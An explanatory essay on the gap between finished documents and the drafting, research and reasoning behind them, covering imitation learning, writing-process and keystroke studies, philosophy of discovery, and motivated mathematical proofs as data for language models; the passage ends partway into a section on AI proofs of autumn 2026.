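# Finished Documents and the Thinking, Drafting and Acting Behind Them

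## What a finished text records and what a language model copies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote for other people to read, such as books, news articles, manuals, forum posts and computer code. Authors cut and reordered most of this text before publishing it, and left out the notes, searches and failed attempts behind it. This difference between the finished text and the work that produced it affects what a model can learn about thinking and acting from reading alone, and is one reason developers have looked for other kinds of data.

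An invented example makes the gap easier to see. Here is a paragraph from a local history leaflet:

> The ferry at Marl Point stopped running in March 1931. A road bridge had opened two miles upstream in 1929, and the boat carried fewer than twenty passengers a day in its last winter. The council sold it for scrap.

And here is a log of the half hour in which its author wrote it:

- 10:02. Types "The Depression killed the Marl Point ferry." Stops. Deletes it.
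- 10:05. Opens the council minutes for 1931. The clerk gives passenger counts and blames the new bridge.
- 10:21. Types the sentence about the bridge, then the one about the ferry's last month, then the one about the scrap sale.
- 10:26. Adds that the last ferryman refused to hand over the boat. The only source is a letter from his grandson, so the claim goes.
- 10:31. Swaps the first two sentences.
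- 10:33. Sends the paragraph to the printer.

The paragraph is a finished text, which is a document in the form its author released, without the drafts, pauses and discarded attempts behind it. The log is a process record, which is any data that preserves steps on the way to a result, such as keystrokes, drafts, edits or notes. It also comes close to being a trajectory, which is a time-ordered sequence of what an actor observed and what it did next. The author saw the minutes at 10:05 and wrote about the bridge at 10:21, so a reader of the log can connect the two. A folder of dated drafts would also be a process record, but it would be a poor trajectory because it would show that the author removed the Depression and added the bridge, but not that the author saw the minutes in between. Even the log doesn't record why the author stopped at 10:02. The author may have half-remembered a photograph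 of the bridge, or may just have felt uneasy about a large claim.

### Predicting the next token

Developers train a language model to continue text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", which most people will continue with "lamb", as will a model. The model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as simply a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token based on the tokens so far.

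Training works through a document from left to right. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program looks up the probability that it gave to the token the author in fact used. For a document of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The program adds up these scores over the whole collection and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the total. A token to which the model gave probability 1 contributes log 1 = 0, the highest possible score. A probability of one half contributes −0.69, and one in a hundred contributes −4.6. The total therefore rises when the model learns anything that helps it predict the author's next token, including spelling, grammar, facts about the world, and how certain kinds of argument tend to go.

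By the chain rule of probability, that sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole document. The ideal model by this measure therefore produces finished documents with the same frequencies as the world that the collection came from. The score does not depend directly on truth, so if the leaflet has the wrong year, the model scores better by predicting the wrong year.

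Roboticists call this method imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying examples of someone else's behaviour. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the learner gets only demonstrations, with no reward to indicate how well it is doing. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, researchers record an expert and then train a model to predict the expert's next action from the current situation. For a self-driving car, the situation might be the camera image and the action a turn of the wheel.

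Next-token prediction is a special case of this, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment's only response is to append that token to the text. A trajectory, in this formal sense, is a list of ever longer openings of the same document, each with the token that extended it.

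### What the writer had and the model lacks

The mathematics is exact, but the "expert" in it is a strange sort of writer. The author of the leaflet never passed through most of the states on that list. The author typed the bridge sentence before the ferry sentence, on a page where a sentence about the Depression had stood twenty minutes earlier. Rohatgi and colleagues call token-by-token generation "accretive", meaning that the current state always contains the entire past. A writer's page is different, because deleting is one of the things a writer can do, and the opening of a finished text bears no trace of it. What the model clones is an imaginary author who composes from the first word to the last and takes nothing back. (Few people draft like that.)

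This imaginary author also seems to know facts without looking them up. The person who wrote "The ferry at Marl Point stopped running in March 1931" got the year from the council minutes, but the model must predict it from the nine words before it. The first time the model processes those words, it can only spread its probability over the plausible years, unless some other document mentions the ferry.

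Most work on imitation learning implicitly assumes that the learner and the expert see the same state. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study what happens when they do not, for example when a human driver sees more of the scene than the car's sensors do. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the missing items hidden confounders, which are variables present in the environment but not recorded in the demonstrations. If the expert could see them, they are privileged information. A writer's privileged information includes the goal of the piece, the notes, the sources, the deleted text, and what the editor said on the phone.

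It also includes thoughts that never had a written form. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed end result of a longer thought process, and call the unrecorded part latent thought. Their example is a line by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". Writing it took some knowledge of how GPT-4 learned from human writing and a comparison with what happens to a caterpillar. A writer produces both a thought $Z$ and a text $X$, with probability $p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$. Ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses only the text, $X$.

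A model in that position can still do something sensible about $Z$, which is to average over it. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z).$$

In words, the prediction averages what authors with different knowledge and goals would write next, weighting each by how likely that author is given the text so far. Swamy and colleagues write their copier's behaviour in the same form. The prediction can improve as the text gets longer, because each sentence reveals a little more about the author. Andreas argues that language models do infer some of an author's beliefs and goals this way, so a learner may recover some of what a text leaves unsaid.

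Averaging works well as long as the model only predicts what someone else wrote, but the model can go wrong when it does the writing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A copier studies records of these games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In the records, the expert opens box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half, and always finds a prize.

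Now the copier plays alone. It picks at random, as it must. But in every game it has studied the opened box held the prize, so once it has picked box 1 it predicts a prize with certainty, when the right figure is one half. The copier has mistaken its own guess for evidence. Coming from the expert, a choice really was evidence about the boxes; coming from the copier, it is a coin toss. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the copier's own choice as an intervention from outside, one that leaves the odds on the boxes where they were:

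$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = P(\text{prize in box 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same thing could happen with the leaflet. Suppose a model writing about an obscure ferry has to put a year after "March" and puts 1934. In finished text, a year stated flatly usually means that somebody looked it up, so the model may go on to write as if 1934 were settled. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the problem shrinks when the copier can observe enough to work out the hidden fact, and a model with the council minutes in front of it is in much the same position as the author was.

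### Editing, selection and performance

Sorting the missing material by how it went missing is useful because the cause determines where someone might recover it.

Editing removes steps from documents that do get published. In his rough draft of the Declaration of Independence, Thomas Jefferson wrote "citizens" heavily over another word. Scientists at the Library of Congress (2010) examined the draft with hyperspectral imaging, which captures a page at many wavelengths of light, and confirmed that he had first written "our fellow subjects". Readers can arguably learn more about 1776 from the correction than from either word alone, but they cannot see it in the final Declaration. The sentence that contained it was also dropped, though a similar phrase survived, according to the library's announcement as reprinted by the National Coalition for History.

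Selection leaves out whole documents when people never write them, or write them and keep them to themselves. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* tracked 3.9 million users over 17 days and found that 71% of them wrote some content and then held it back at the last minute, with posts held back more often than comments. No collection of public posts contains that text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then filter out harmful content and remove duplicates before training begins.

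Performance needs no deletion at all, because the author shapes the content for readers from the first keystroke. Recipes are a homely case. The writer of Slate's *Layers of Deceit* (2012) followed a *New York Times* recipe in which onions caramelise in about ten minutes, and needed 28. The article's explanation is that honest times would turn a lot of half-hour dinners into dinners of more than an hour. At least one cookbook author has owned up. Howard, in *R-Rated Onions*, admits to having written "cook onions until caramelized, about 10 minutes" at least 25 times in a single book, and now gives a method that takes over 45. (Howard's defence is that the phrase really meant soft, brown in spots, and feasible on a Tuesday night.)

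A model trained on cookbooks will learn to write "10 minutes" there, which is correct under its training objective. Assuming that Howard never wrote "45" and crossed it out, the manuscripts wouldn't reveal the actual cooking time, but a kitchen timer would.

The categories overlap. The leaflet's writer made an edit, swapping two sentences, for the reader's sake. Selection and performance can also come from the same worry about an audience. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about the difference between their private and public opinions. It places complete silence and adjusted opinion on one continuum but measures them separately, with good reason. When people who hold an unpopular view keep quiet, a learner that reads the posts will undercount them. When they post a version closer to what the group wants to hear,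 the learner will also overcount the other side.

### Training beyond finished text

Developers continue training a current model after pretraining, and some of the later stages relate directly to what finished text leaves out. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It is still mostly imitation. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both pretraining and fine-tuning on examples as mostly next-token prediction, so the main change is in whose text the model copies.

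Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it does not need an author to copy. Attempts that score well become more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands or using a web browser. The record it leaves is a trajectory in the same sense as the log above.

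Each of these offers a way to restore something that finished text lacks, usually with some drawback, but it is not clear which omissions matter to a learner or which can be repaired. The false start at 10:02 is probably of no use to a model that only has to produce leaflets. For a model that also has to do the research, the move from a confident first sentence to the council minutes may be the most useful part of the half hour. A word processor's version history would preserve the deleted sentence but not the minutes, which were open in another window.

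## How people plan, draft and revise

*A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (Linda Flower and John Hayes, 1981) gives the best-known account of how people write. Flower and Hayes worked from recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote, and inferred three processes. Planning means finding ideas, organising them and setting goals for the piece. Translating means putting the ideas into words. Reviewing means reading what is already on the page and changing it where necessary.

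Any of these processes can interrupt any other. A writer halfway through a sentence may notice that the previous paragraph overstates something, go back to soften it, find that the next point no longer follows, and start planning again. In Flower and Hayes's model, a component called the monitor controls this switching. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) explain in *The Work of Writing* that the monitor also accounts for differences between writers, because it sets the order in which each person uses the processes.

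Writers can differ greatly in how much they plan before drafting. *Writing Traits* (Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues, 2026) contrasts interviews with two novelists. John Irving reported planning meticulously and always knowing what he would say before he began, while Joan Didion said that her fiction grew from a first sentence and its structure came later. *Planning, Tinkering, and Writing to Learn* (Driscoll, 2025) describes a similar split in a study of 198 scholars, some of whom outline extensively, while others write to discover their ideas or do both. A reader would have trouble telling from the published work which approach the writer had used.

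Thinking aloud captures only the thoughts a writer can notice and put into words, and it may change how they write. Flower and Hayes learned little this way about how people form sentences, because writers mostly don't know how they do it. In 2012, Hayes's *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* removed the monitor, planning and reviewing from the model. The newer version has parts that propose ideas, turn them into language, transcribe it and evaluate the results. In this version, people plan by using those parts, since even an outline takes ideas, words, typing and judgement.

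### Ideas that come from drafting

In both versions, the writer's ideas are already stored in memory and need only the right cue. Galbraith and Baaijen think that drafting creates many of them. In their model, a writer's knowledge of a topic is stored in the strengths of many connections, as in an artificial neural network. A question activates the network, which settles on a message that fits only part of what the writer knows. The writer puts that message into words. The new sentence then feeds back into the network and suppresses the content it has expressed, so the next pass produces something else, often a qualification and sometimes a contradiction.

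One participant in their research was writing about whether dependence on the internet was a good development. She listed good and bad effects, asked whether these meant banning the internet, answered no, and remembered an alcohol industry slogan about drinking in moderation. She played with the slogan for a few sentences and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation". She pasted this in as her title, deleted all the paragraphs that had led her to it, and wrote a short new conclusion.

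If Galbraith and Baaijen are right, the deleted paragraphs were where she worked out what she thought, and a model trained on her finished essay would get the conclusion without them. The evidence is suggestive. They cite a 2004 study by Klein in which students thought aloud while explaining simple science demonstrations. A substantial minority of those whose explanations improved wrote down a first explanation and immediately rejected it, without any explicit reasoning. Baaijen and Galbraith then tested the idea with keystroke records in *Discovery Through Writing*. Writers' understanding developed more when they produced sentences spontaneously and when they revised the text globally, but one of these habits was associated with better text and the other with worse. This fits the theory and would explain why good editing might remove useful thinking, but it is a correlation, so it cannot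 show that the sentences produced the ideas.

### Pauses, bursts and the two-second rule

Keystroke logging uses a background program to record every key press, so writers don't have to describe their own thinking. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) collected a corpus of these logs, described in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, that are detailed enough to replay the writing of each essay. Each entry gives when a key was pressed and released, the time since the previous press, the cursor position, the word count so far, the exact change to the text, and the type of change, such as input, deletion or paste.

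Researchers usually divide the replay into pauses and bursts. A burst is a run of text that the writer produces without pausing or revising. In *Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing*, Vasylets and Marín (2025) review how researchers interpret both. Pauses tend to be longest between paragraphs, shorter between sentences, and shorter still between and within words, which suggests that writers plan larger units at larger boundaries. Longer bursts usually indicate that the writer turns ideas into language more easily. An early study found that adults composed in bursts of about nine words.

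All of this depends on what counts as a pause, and most studies use a threshold of two seconds. Torrance and Conijn (2023), in *Methods for studying the writing time-course*, point out that this number doesn't come from any theory of writing. Processing that takes longer than two seconds probably does differ from faster processing, but they say the same of almost any threshold between a quarter of a second and ten seconds. A threshold long enough to isolate pauses for planning a sentence will miss shorter hesitations over spelling. A two-second threshold also treats a gap of 1.9 seconds the same as one of 0.2 seconds.

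Dux Speltz and colleagues avoid the threshold by treating the gaps as a mixture of two overlapping distributions, which they separate statistically. One contains the rapid intervals in which the fingers just move to the next key, typically averaging 150 to 170 milliseconds in competent adult typists. The other contains hesitations, in which unfinished planning delays the next key.

A pause can mean different things in different tasks, even when it is measured well. Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, logged 463 eighth-graders doing all three. When copying an article, the students paused between words, probably to look at it. When drafting, they paused for longer at the starts of sentences and backspaced a lot. When editing, they paused for a very long time before jumping to another place in the text. An analyst who didn't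 know which task a student was doing could easily mistake looking at a source for thinking.

### Five papers in 62,000 edits

Most logging studies cover a single short sitting, but in *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed ten computer science graduate students for four months as they wrote five research papers. A browser extension compared the visible text before and after each key press in Overleaf, an online editor, and saved the difference, producing a record of 61,504 edits. Two of the researchers replayed the edits and labelled each with one of 15 writer's intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text, adding a citation or improving clarity.

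The writers did not write their papers from top to bottom. In 57% of working sessions, the writer had three or more different intentions. Drafting continued throughout the projects, with 221 stretches of text production in the first third and 227 in the last third. Stretches of work on clarity rose from 43 to 99 over the same periods, so revision became more common without replacing drafting.

The counts of words added and deleted show roughly how much text never reached the final papers. The last column is calculated from those counts.

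| Project | Words added | Words deleted | Deleted per 100 added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17,387 | 11,739 | 68 |
| 2 | 23,835 | 15,158 | 64 |
| 3 | 7,779 | 2,308 | 30 |
| 4 | 12,448 | 7,621 | 61 |
| 5 | 57,511 | 25,853 | 45 |
| All | 118,960 | 62,679 | 53 |

The students deleted about 53 words for every 100 they added. This overstates how much they threw away, because text they moved, or deleted and retyped, counts as both a deletion and an addition. If they had moved 10,000 of the deleted words rather than discarding them, for example, the true figure would be about 48 per 100. But they would have had to move a lot of text for the deletions to be negligible.

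The labels need more caution than the counts because they are the researchers' judgements about what a writer was trying to do, which the writers did not confirm. The two annotators reached an agreement score of 0.71 on a sample of about 1,000 edits, where 1 would be perfect. They labelled all back-and-forth within an unfinished sentence as text production, and used the revision label only when the writer returned after finishing the sentence, so much of the interruption that Flower and Hayes described does not show up in the labels. Planning made up only about 10% of edits, but the extension did not record outlines in other programs or ideas people worked out on a walk.

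### Teaching a model to write like a student

Le and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from these records by giving them the text before an edit and asking for the writer's next intention. They scored the answers by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by missing cases of a label and by applying the label wrongly. Fine-tuning on the data raised the score of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, from 0.04 to 0.64. It raised the score of a larger model, Llama-8B, only from 0.12 to 0.13, perhaps because Llama-8B had one pass through the data compared with BERT's ten. GPT-5 scored 0.41 without fine-tuning.

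That last number is less impressive than it looks. Text production accounts for 57% of all the labels, so a program that always answered "text production" would score about 0.42 if the test data had the same mix. BERT clearly beat that, but some of its score may come from test passages that nearly matched its training data. The researchers split the data into training and test sets at random, and neighbouring edits often have nearly identical text and the same label.

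Writing was harder. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B to make edits as well as to predict intentions, then had it revise four abstracts for 100 rounds each. By the automatic measures, it used a wider range of intentions than the original model and switched between drafting and revising more as people do. The human judges were not won over. All three preferred the original model's final text for grammar and logic, and all three thought that the original's process looked more human too. The fine-tuned model's edits matched its stated intention about 16 times in 100, against 38 for the original. (In one round, when the intention was to generate ideas, it deleted the abstract.)

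One explanation Le and colleagues offer is that each training example showed a single edit without the edits that led up to it. The training data split the students' sequence of edits into thousands of separate steps. Whether training on longer stretches of the same record would work better remains an open question.

### Better essays and fewer deletions

The KLiCKe corpus includes far more writers, but each spent much less time writing. Tian and colleagues collected 4,992 argumentative essays from adults in the United States, each written in about 30 minutes on a question adapted from an old college entrance exam. At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6.

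In a sample of 400 essays, the better ones had a lower share of deletions and a higher share of insertions. The link with deletions is tiny, so it is weak evidence that good writers get things right the first time. Deletions contributed 0.5% of what the statistical model could explain about the scores, the least of any measure in it, while typing speed and vocabulary together contributed 75%. Tian and colleagues suggest that many deletions fix spelling and grammar as people type, while people more often insert text when they go back to change the meaning. If so, the result reflects the kind of revision more than the amount.

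The set-up also discouraged slow writing. People were told not to consult sources and got a warning if they stopped for more than two minutes or moved to another window. The ferry leaflet's writer would have set off both warnings by reading the council minutes. This result doesn't imply that the ScholaWrite students, who had months and were reporting research, would have written better papers by deleting less.

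### Sentences that start almost at once

Torrance and Conijn give good evidence that writers do not deliberate over every sentence, even though they often stop, delete and jump around. They report a reanalysis of short argumentative essays by adolescents, in which more than half of the sentences began after a pause averaging about 0.43 seconds. The remaining pauses averaged only about 1.2 seconds, so a two-second threshold would miss many of them.

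Nobody can consciously compare several versions of a sentence in 0.43 seconds. Torrance and Conijn's explanation is that writers plan the next sentence while they are still typing the last one. Much of this planning is quick, automatic and hidden from the writer, so it never takes the form of words that anyone could write down. They don't deny that people also stop and reason, but they argue that a theory built on deliberate problem-solving leaves out much of what competent writers do.

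This complicates the idea that every text has a hidden verbal thought behind it. When Ruan and colleagues treat latent thought as something a model can infer and write out, the written version may supply words for a process that had none. The imaginary author who composes straight through also seems a little less strange, at least within a fluent paragraph, since a real author may well have gone from one sentence to the next without stopping. However, school essays on general topics are easier to write this way than work that needs research. A writer who still has to look up a date in the archives will take longer than half a second to start the sentence that uses it.

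### What a log captures and what it cannot

A keystroke log records the order in which someone wrote a text, the words they deleted, and the time between actions. It would preserve the internet essayist's deleted paragraphs and show that her title came from the end of her draft.

But a log doesn't show what a writer does during a pause. The ferry author's 16 minutes with the council minutes would look the same as 16 minutes spent making tea. A log can also miss co-authors' work. Four of the five ScholaWrite projects had three or four authors each, and only one author from each of those four contributed data.

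Other instruments can fill some of the gaps. A screen recording would show the minutes. Eye-tracking can show when a writer is rereading. Dux Speltz and colleagues cite earlier work in which students spent about 13% of their writing time looking back at their own text, although only 36% of those looks involved sustained reading. Le and colleagues suggest adding think-aloud recordings and writing journals, which might explain why the leaflet's author stopped at 10:02. They also note that people may have declined to take part because sharing raw keystrokes would leave them exposed. Even with all these instruments, a willing writer could not report how a sentence took shape while they were still writing the previous one.

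## Discovery and justification in mathematics and science

Whether readers need the history of a text depends on what they want from it. A reader who wants to know if the ferry at Marl Point stopped in March 1931 can check the council minutes and ignore how the leaflet's author came to open them. But the half hour that the author left out matters to a reader who wants to learn how to research a leaflet. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about whether the process of discovery contains anything systematic enough to learn.

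### Reichenbach's two contexts

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how a scientist actually reached a conclusion, including any wrong turns. The context of justification is the argument that supports the conclusion. In *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, Aufrecht (2018) uses relativity as an example, placing the evidence for the theory in the context of justification and the details of Einstein's life in the context of discovery.

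Reichenbach wanted psychologists to study how people actually think and philosophers to study a "rational reconstruction" of that thinking, which sets out the argument in an order that a reader can follow and examine. He illustrated this with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it in public. The public version comes close to a rational reconstruction. As Aufrecht stresses, Reichenbach treated reconstruction as a kind of description, so the philosopher should reproduce the scientist's argument, including any logical errors, and criticise it afterwards.

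On this account, journals and textbooks consist largely of scientists' rational reconstructions of their own work, so a model trained on them learns to continue such reconstructions.

It is tempting to read the two contexts as stages in time, so that a scientist first has an idea and then defends it. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene prefers to treat them as two questions that anyone can ask about a claim at any time: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? The leaflet shows why this matters. If the contexts are stages, the author's visit to the council minutes at 10:05 has to fall into one or the other. If they are questions, the visit helps to answer both, because the minutes changed the author's mind and are also good evidence about the bridge. An author who cuts everything that looks like discovery may therefore cut some of the justification too. (Aufrecht doubts that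 Hoyningen-Huene's version is what Reichenbach meant, but it is the more useful one here.)

### Whether discovery has a logic

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that discovery is a leap that no rule can produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces part of this view to William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 that discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace. If the view is right, readers lose little when a paper leaves out how a discovery was made, since there was no method to copy.

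But Whewell did not think happy thoughts came at random. He compared the fact that sets one off to a spark that fires a gun already loaded and pointed. He also thought that after a happy thought, the scientist still had to go back and forth between the idea and the facts, making each more exact, before testing the result. Whewell believed he could give guidance on that part.

Later critics defended more of the process. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the 1950s that scientists have reasons for thinking a hypothesis worth trying that differ from their reasons for thinking it true. An astronomer with a puzzling orbit will try some curves before others and can often say why. Thomas Nickles drew attention to older theories of method, such as Francis Bacon's, in which following the right procedure both produced a claim and supported it. With such a method, an author who leaves out how a result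 was reached also leaves out part of the support for it.

Imre Lakatos made a similar argument about mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*, a book written as a classroom dialogue. The class is discussing Euler's formula, the claim that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then proposes as a counterexample a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

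The class could declare that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron. Or it could look for the step in the proof that fails for hollow cubes and turn that step into a condition of the theorem. Lakatos thought that mathematicians arrive at many of their definitions through quarrels of this sort. A student who meets only the finished definition, on page one of a textbook, has no way to tell which clause is there because of a hollow cube. (Lakatos tidied up too. His dialogue is a reconstruction, and he put much of the real history in the footnotes.)

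### Medawar on the scientific paper

The biologist Peter Medawar, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1960, answered yes to the title of his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964). He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that scientists make up data or draw the wrong conclusions.

Medawar criticized the standard biology paper, which runs from introduction and previous work through methods and results to discussion. He said that authors have to pretend in the results section that facts flowed into their empty minds, and then pretend in the discussion to ask whether the information means anything. He thought the real order was nearly the reverse. A scientist starts with an expectation, which comes from guesswork or inspiration, and this expectation determines which observations count as relevant and which experiments are worth doing. Medawar wanted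 authors to put the discussion first.

Many papers now state a hypothesis in the introduction, which partly answers his objection. But an author can write that hypothesis after seeing the results, and the paper will look the same.

Papers exist so that other people can check results, which is a good defence of leaving out how those results were reached. A chemist who wants to repeat a synthesis does not need to read about the three weeks in which it failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has been a common view since the nineteenth century that the merit of an idea does not depend on how someone arrived at it. Medawar's word "fraud" seems too strong for a convention that most working scientists understand. But they understand it because they have also worked in laboratories, so this defence does not extend to a learner who has only the papers.

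The defence also depends on authors including everything a checker needs. In 1881 Louis Pasteur vaccinated sheep against anthrax in a public trial at Pouilly-le-Fort, near Paris. He let his audience believe that he had weakened the bacteria by exposing them to oxygen, a method he was promoting. The historian Gerald Geison studied Pasteur's notebooks for *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995) and found that the sheep had received a different vaccine, which Pasteur's colleague Charles Chamberland had made with potassium dichromate. Nobody could have repeated the trial from the public account. Medawar had excluded misreported facts from his argument, but an author who wants a clean story can drop an awkward fact as easily as a false start, or decide not to publish an experiment that found nothing.

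Medawar thought deduction was different, because deriving a theorem from axioms could both discover the result and prove it. Few mathematicians would say they work this way. The rules of deduction determine which steps are allowed, but a mathematician working on a problem still has to choose among a vast number of them.

### One proof, worked twice

George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote a good deal about problem-solving, argued in 1949 that authors should help readers see where each step of a proof comes from. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) takes up his idea of such a "motivated proof".

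Suppose that $x$ belongs to some number system with the usual rules of addition and multiplication, and that $x^r = 0$ for some whole number $r$. Only 0 has this property in ordinary arithmetic, but in arithmetic modulo 8, where multiples of 8 count as 0, the number 2 has it too, because $2^3 = 8$. The theorem is that $1 + x$ then has an inverse, a number $y$ such that $(1+x)y = 1$.

The usual proof begins by producing $y$ from nowhere. Let

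$$y = 1 - x + x^2 - \dots + (-1)^{r-1}x^{r-1}.$$

When we multiply this by $1+x$, everything in the middle cancels, leaving

$$(1+x)\,y = 1 + (-1)^{r-1}x^r = 1.$$

For $x = 2$ modulo 8, this gives $y = 1 - 2 + 4 = 3$, and $3 \times 3 = 9$, which equals 1 modulo 8. The proof is correct and complete, and a reader could check it in a minute without any idea how to find $y$.

The motivated version starts by admitting that we don't know $y$. The only ingredients to hand are 1 and $x$, so a natural thing to try is a general combination of them with unknown whole-number coefficients:

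$$y = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_mx^m.$$

Multiplying by $1+x$ gives

$$(1+x)\,y = a_0 + (a_1+a_0)x + \dots + (a_m+a_{m-1})x^m + a_mx^{m+1}.$$

We want this to equal 1, so we need $a_0 = 1$ and every other term to vanish. The middle terms vanish only if $a_k = -a_{k-1}$, so the coefficients must alternate between 1 and −1. But the last term vanishes only if $a_m = 0$, and $a_m$ is 1 or −1, so we can't meet all the conditions.

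We have not yet used the fact that $x^r = 0$. If we stop the sum at $m = r-1$, the troublesome last term is $a_mx^r$, which is 0 whatever $a_m$ is. This gives the same $y$ as before, but now the reader has seen why the signs alternate, why the sum stops where it does, and, from the failed attempt, what goes wrong without the assumption about $x$.

The motivated proof is still not a process record. There is no reason to think that whoever first found this inverse went through these steps. Many mathematicians would remember from calculus that $1/(1+x) = 1 - x + x^2 - \dots$ and cut the series short. In Reichenbach's terms, a motivated proof is also a rational reconstruction, but it reconstructs a way someone could have found the result.

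Frieder and colleagues also asked two models of the time, o1-preview and Llama 3.2-90B, to write motivated proofs of five elementary results. Both succeeded on one problem about whole numbers, but more often they wrote what the researchers call pseudo-motivation. One of the results was Cantor's theorem, that any way of assigning one subset of a collection to each of its members leaves out at least one subset. The proof depends on the set of members that do not belong to their assigned subsets. Before introducing this set, o1-preview wrote that an "important question arises", but it did not explain why anyone would ask that question. Llama made two contradictory claims and still arrived at the standard definition of the set. Frieder and colleagues suspect that it had seen the answer in training and was making up a route to it. The test was tiny and both models are long out of date, but the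 failure is what one would expect from a learner that had read many conclusions and few accounts of how people reached them.

### Rabbits out of hats

In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had sometimes worked for weeks to prove a theorem and written up only the last day's work. He imagined fitting every mathematician with a camera to record all their conversations and failed ideas, but thought even this would probably fall short, because most breakthroughs happen in the heads of people who can rarely explain them. He suggested that machines might have to learn the way mathematicians do, through graduate school and endless failure.

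Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist who worked with Frieder on motivated proofs, argued in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025) that the wrong kind of data held AI back in mathematics more than a shortage of data did. Published proofs often introduce objects without explaining where they came from, and only later show that they work. A model that has learned from these proofs will guess an object, check whether it works, and guess again. It has no examples of people examining why a guess failed and adjusting the next one.

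Gowers expected this to lead to a plateau, with models doing well on problems that a suitable expert would find fairly straightforward but struggling with research. To address this, he planned to collect about 1,000 motivated proofs over two years. Contributors would build the proofs on a platform that does not let them type in a formula. They would have to generate it from what was already on the screen, by selecting expressions and choosing from short menus, so that nobody could introduce a formula without showing where it came from. He preferred this to having people write down their streams of consciousness, partly because people quickly forget where an idea came from.

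The forecast held for less than a year. When Gowers (2026) posted *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* on his weblog on 12 August, OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, which he called "extraordinarily impressive". He noted that the models' most famous results so far were nearly all examples or counterexamples, and suggested that the models were succeeding by drawing on a broad knowledge of mathematics and trying many ideas until one worked.

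He thought they still lacked a "nose", the ability to tell when an approach is getting somewhere. The number of possible routes through a hard problem multiplies with each step, and a mathematician with a good nose can abandon most of them early. He often got replies from GPT-5.6 Pro claiming to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

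It was not obvious to Gowers how models would improve at this, because they mostly learn from "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". But he pointed out that human mathematicians don't learn much about research from one another's papers either, and pick it up largely by doing it. He thought models might well acquire a nose within a year or two. He would be confident that they had if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which greatly improved on the previous bounds with a method unlike anything he had considered.

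### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is out of practical reach. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

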